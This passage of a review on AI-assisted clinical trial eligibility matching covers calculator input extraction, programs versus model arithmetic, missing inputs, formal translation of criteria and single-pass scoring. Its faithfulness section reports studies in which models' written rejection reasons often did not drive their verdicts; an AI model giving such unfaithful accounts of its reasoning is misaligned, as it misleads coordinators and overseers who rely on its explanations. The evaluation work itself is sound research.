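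The small model extracted 97.47% of individual inputs correctly. A calculator needs about six inputs on average, so if errors were independent, the model would get all six right about 86% of the time. It would get all four inputs of Cockcroft-Gault right about 90% of the time. The team had also trained the model on notes for the same 55 calculators, so it could do worse on a hospital's own records.

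### Programs against direct arithmetic

The program's own contribution can be measured only if both approaches get the same formula and inputs. Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, did this on all 1,100 verified items. They gave two open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the note, the formula and the correct inputs. The models either did the arithmetic themselves or wrote a short Python program for a separate interpreter to run.

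| Set-up | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Formula and inputs given, model does the arithmetic | 72.02% | 83.47% |
| Formula and inputs given, model writes a program | 75.31% | 90.53% |
| Neither given, model writes a program | 28.04% | 44.71% |

The larger model gained 7.05 points from writing a program (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 14.60). The smaller model's gain of 3.29 points could be chance (−3.49 to 10.38), and Mistral-7B did 7.6 points worse with programs than without. All these models are several generations old, so the size of the gap may not apply to current ones.

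Removing the formula and the inputs lowered accuracy far more than removing the program did, and most of that drop probably came from losing the formula. The team also wrote 22 calculators by hand, which covered 440 of the items. When the models extracted the inputs and passed them to these calculators, about 97% of the answers were correct at both model sizes. When the models wrote their own programs from memory, they got 40% and 58% of the same items right. One error was using ideal body weight in Cockcroft-Gault. This hardly matters for patient A, because her ideal weight is also about 52 kg. If she weighed 75 kg, the error would lower her calculated clearance from 53 to 37 and reverse the verdict.

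Supplying the formula is only safe if somebody has checked it. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found that 28 of the 55 formula texts they had prepared were wrong or incomplete, so they corrected them and reran the tests. They recommend using a verified calculator if one exists, a generated program if not, and giving no answer if neither is trustworthy. A trial with a kidney criterion can use a verified calculator, since Cockcroft-Gault takes one line of code.

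Kumar, Seifi and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Powered Clinical Calculator Chatbot Backed by Verifiable Clinical Calculators*, tested GPT-4o with 11 checked calculators, including both kidney formulas. The calculators reduced incorrect results from 16.8% of queries to none when users wrote in full sentences, and from 18% to 2.4% when they used medical shorthand. The remaining errors all involved a score for blood clots in the lung, where the model had passed wrong values to the calculator. Paraphrasing can therefore still cause errors when a model uses a tool, because the model must first extract the right values from the text.

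### When an input is missing

Even with checked calculators, GPT-4o assumed a required value instead of asking for it in 2% of queries written in full sentences. Vera Zúñiga measured the effect of such assumptions. He generated 1,200 emergency cases for six calculators, including Cockcroft-Gault, and left out each input with a probability of 30%. By design, half of the notes did not contain enough information to determine the risk category. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked every fact as present, absent or unknown, and a program computed the range of scores still possible. A simulated clinician answered questions.

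| Policy | Correct category | Questions per case | Risk category too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing input | 99.4% | 1.78 | 0.1% |
| Ask only if the answer could change the category | 99.4% | 0.92 | 0.1% |
| Treat missing inputs as normal | 91.2% | 0.21 | 8.5% |
| Let Claude Opus 5.5 decide what to ask | 99.6% | 0.99 | 0.1% |

Treating missing values as normal put about one patient in twelve into too low a risk category. For a kidney criterion, the same error would admit people whose kidneys are too weak for the drug. Claude Opus 5.5 did as well as the program here, but was less accurate (83.5% against 87.0%) when the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong or vague answers. The high accuracies are optimistic because a model from the same family as Haiku wrote the notes. The documented facts were enough to determine the category in only 52% of 584 real case reports.

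The same method works for patient A. If her record has no weight, her clearance could be anywhere from about 28 mL/min at 40 kg to 85 at 120 kg. The limit of 50 lies inside that range, so the system has to ask for her weight. If her creatinine were 3.0 mg/dL, her clearance would be at most 31 even at 120 kg, and the system could reject her without asking.

Vera Zúñiga also found that a correct program can disagree with a benchmark. His code reproduced only 51% of MedCalc-Bench's Cockcroft-Gault answers from the benchmark's own inputs, because the benchmark switches between actual, ideal and adjusted weight.

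### Turning criteria into formal conditions

The comparison with the limit can also go wrong if the system misreads the criterion. VERDICT, described in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), uses a language model to translate a trial's criteria and the patient's facts into logical conditions. A solver then works out the verdict, lists any assumptions and finds the smallest change that would reverse the verdict.

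In an audit of 348 criteria from 40 trials, the translation preserved the meaning of 1,088 of 1,092 single conditions, such as one age limit or one laboratory value. It got 328 criteria (94.3%) entirely right. Most errors were in how it combined conditions, with eight cases of wrong nesting and seven of mishandled negation. In at least four trials, the translation also lost one end of a range, such as turning "aged 18 to 65" into "age at least 18". Another language model graded the translations and accepted reasonable paraphrases, so the true error rate could be higher.

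Translation errors changed 10 of 363 verdicts (2.8%) on patients from TREC 2021, a small part of the 59 disagreements with the benchmark. In 31 of the disagreements, the system and the benchmark made different assumptions about facts missing from the record. Like the solver-based system that Qu and colleagues tested, VERDICT could accept patient A if no earlier step had calculated her clearance, but it would at least list the assumption.

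A related system, described by Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SATIR*, stores such conditions in a database to search thousands of trials at once. It still has a language model make the final match from the original text, for two main reasons:

- Some criteria have no standard medical term. SATIR can record "adequate social support for follow-up" only as a free-text label, which the database cannot check.
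- Database queries are less expressive than the full logical conditions. The search drops whatever it cannot translate safely, so it returns some trials that the patient cannot join.

On 59 synthetic patients, SATIR found 92% to 94% of the suitable trials that any tested method found, compared with 54% to 70% for TrialGPT's search. GPT-5 judged which trials were suitable. On official TREC 2022 labels, SATIR's recall was 45% to 54%, and TrialGPT's was 14% to 27%.

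SATIR handles missing facts by assuming that a doctor would have recorded anything important. This is reasonable for a ruptured appendix, which a patient probably didn't have if the record doesn't mention it, and a mistake does less harm in a first search than in a final decision. The assumption does not work for weight, because a missing entry gives no information about what the patient weighs.

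### A verdict in a single pass

In *TrialJev*, Ibrahim, Hamblin and Haibe-Kains (2026) instead trained open models to score "eligible" and "excluded" directly from their hidden states, without writing anything. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data to write a one-word verdict. The test used 6,975 pairs of trials and synthetic patients from TREC 2022.

| Model | Direct score | Written one-word verdict | Time to write, relative to scoring |
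|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.27% | 78.34% | 2.45 times |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.97% | 79.87% | 2.62 times |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 81.84% | 79.93% | 2.70 times |

Answering "eligible" every time would score 56.47%. Only the difference for Qwen3.8-27B was clearly larger than chance would explain. The larger models took about 0.18 seconds to score one pair, so a hospital could rank hundreds of trials for a patient in a minute or two.

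These figures come from one-word verdicts, which contain no written reasoning, so they do not show that such reasoning is useless. The team also asked models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict on each of 200 pairs. The models took 68 to 139 times as long as TrialJev and were 17.5 to 29.5 points less accurate. However, they had not been trained for the task, and 20 to 61 of each model's 200 answers hit a length limit before reaching a verdict.

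TrialJev gives one score for a whole trial and does not identify the criterion a patient failed. If it rejected patient A, staff could not tell whether it had calculated her clearance, lowered the score because of her age or rejected her on another criterion. Ibrahim and colleagues intend it for choosing which trials to examine first, while a clinician or a slower system provides the reasons.

### Does the written number decide the verdict?

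A model's verdict may not depend on its written reasoning, even when that reasoning seems to show how the model reached it. One test is to remove the stated reason and see whether the verdict changes.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, the VERDICT paper, applied this test to several matchers that reason in ordinary language. One model edited each rejected patient's record so that the stated reasons for rejection no longer held, and a second model discarded faulty edits. The best of these matchers, GPT-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning, switched to "eligible" in 65.0% of the remaining cases. TrialGPT switched in 61.1% and the worst matcher in 26.6%. VERDICT switched in 84.3%. It fell short of 100% because a language model still had to read the edited record.

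When a verdict stays the same after an edit, the explanation may be incomplete rather than false, because the patient may have failed two criteria when the matcher listed only one. Some edits were also faulty, since a clinician who checked a small sample judged only about 80% of them valid. Even so, a coordinator who trusted these explanations would often be wrong about what was keeping a patient out of a trial.

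The proposed check for a written clearance is to stop the model after it writes the number, change the number and let the model continue. The experimenter also has to remove the working above the number, because the model could recover the old value from it. Separately changing the weight in the record shows whether the verdict follows the written number or the recorded weight.

| Weight in the record | Clearance in the text | Verdict follows the text | Verdict follows the record |
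|---|---|---|---|
| 52 kg | 37 | Fails | Fails |
| 52 kg | 53 | Meets | Fails |
| 75 kg | 37 | Fails | Meets |
| 75 kg | 53 | Meets | Meets |

Changing 37 to 45 should leave the verdict at "fails". If the verdict changes, the edit itself may be the cause. The model may also recalculate the number and correct it, which is good behaviour and should be counted separately. If a service does not allow edits to the model's reasoning, the experimenter can give the model a calculator and change the result it returns. The check is unnecessary when a program makes the comparison, because the verdict then depends on the number by design.

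### What a tool cannot supply

A program can check whether an ECOG grade of 2 is within a limit of 0–1, but it cannot produce the grade from "manages at home, tires easily". Someone has to judge what the patient can do, and clinicians often disagree about that.

A tool can still do part of the work. In a proposed version, the model would extract the facts behind the grade (work, self-care and time in bed) and mark each as known or unknown, and a program would then list the grades still possible. If a note says a woman looks after herself and is up most of the day, but doesn't mention work or strenuous activity, she could be grade 0, 1 or 2. She meets a limit of 0–2, but someone would have to ask what work she can do to tell whether she meets a limit of 0–1. If she says she does "a bit of filing on good days", a person still has to decide whether that counts as light work.
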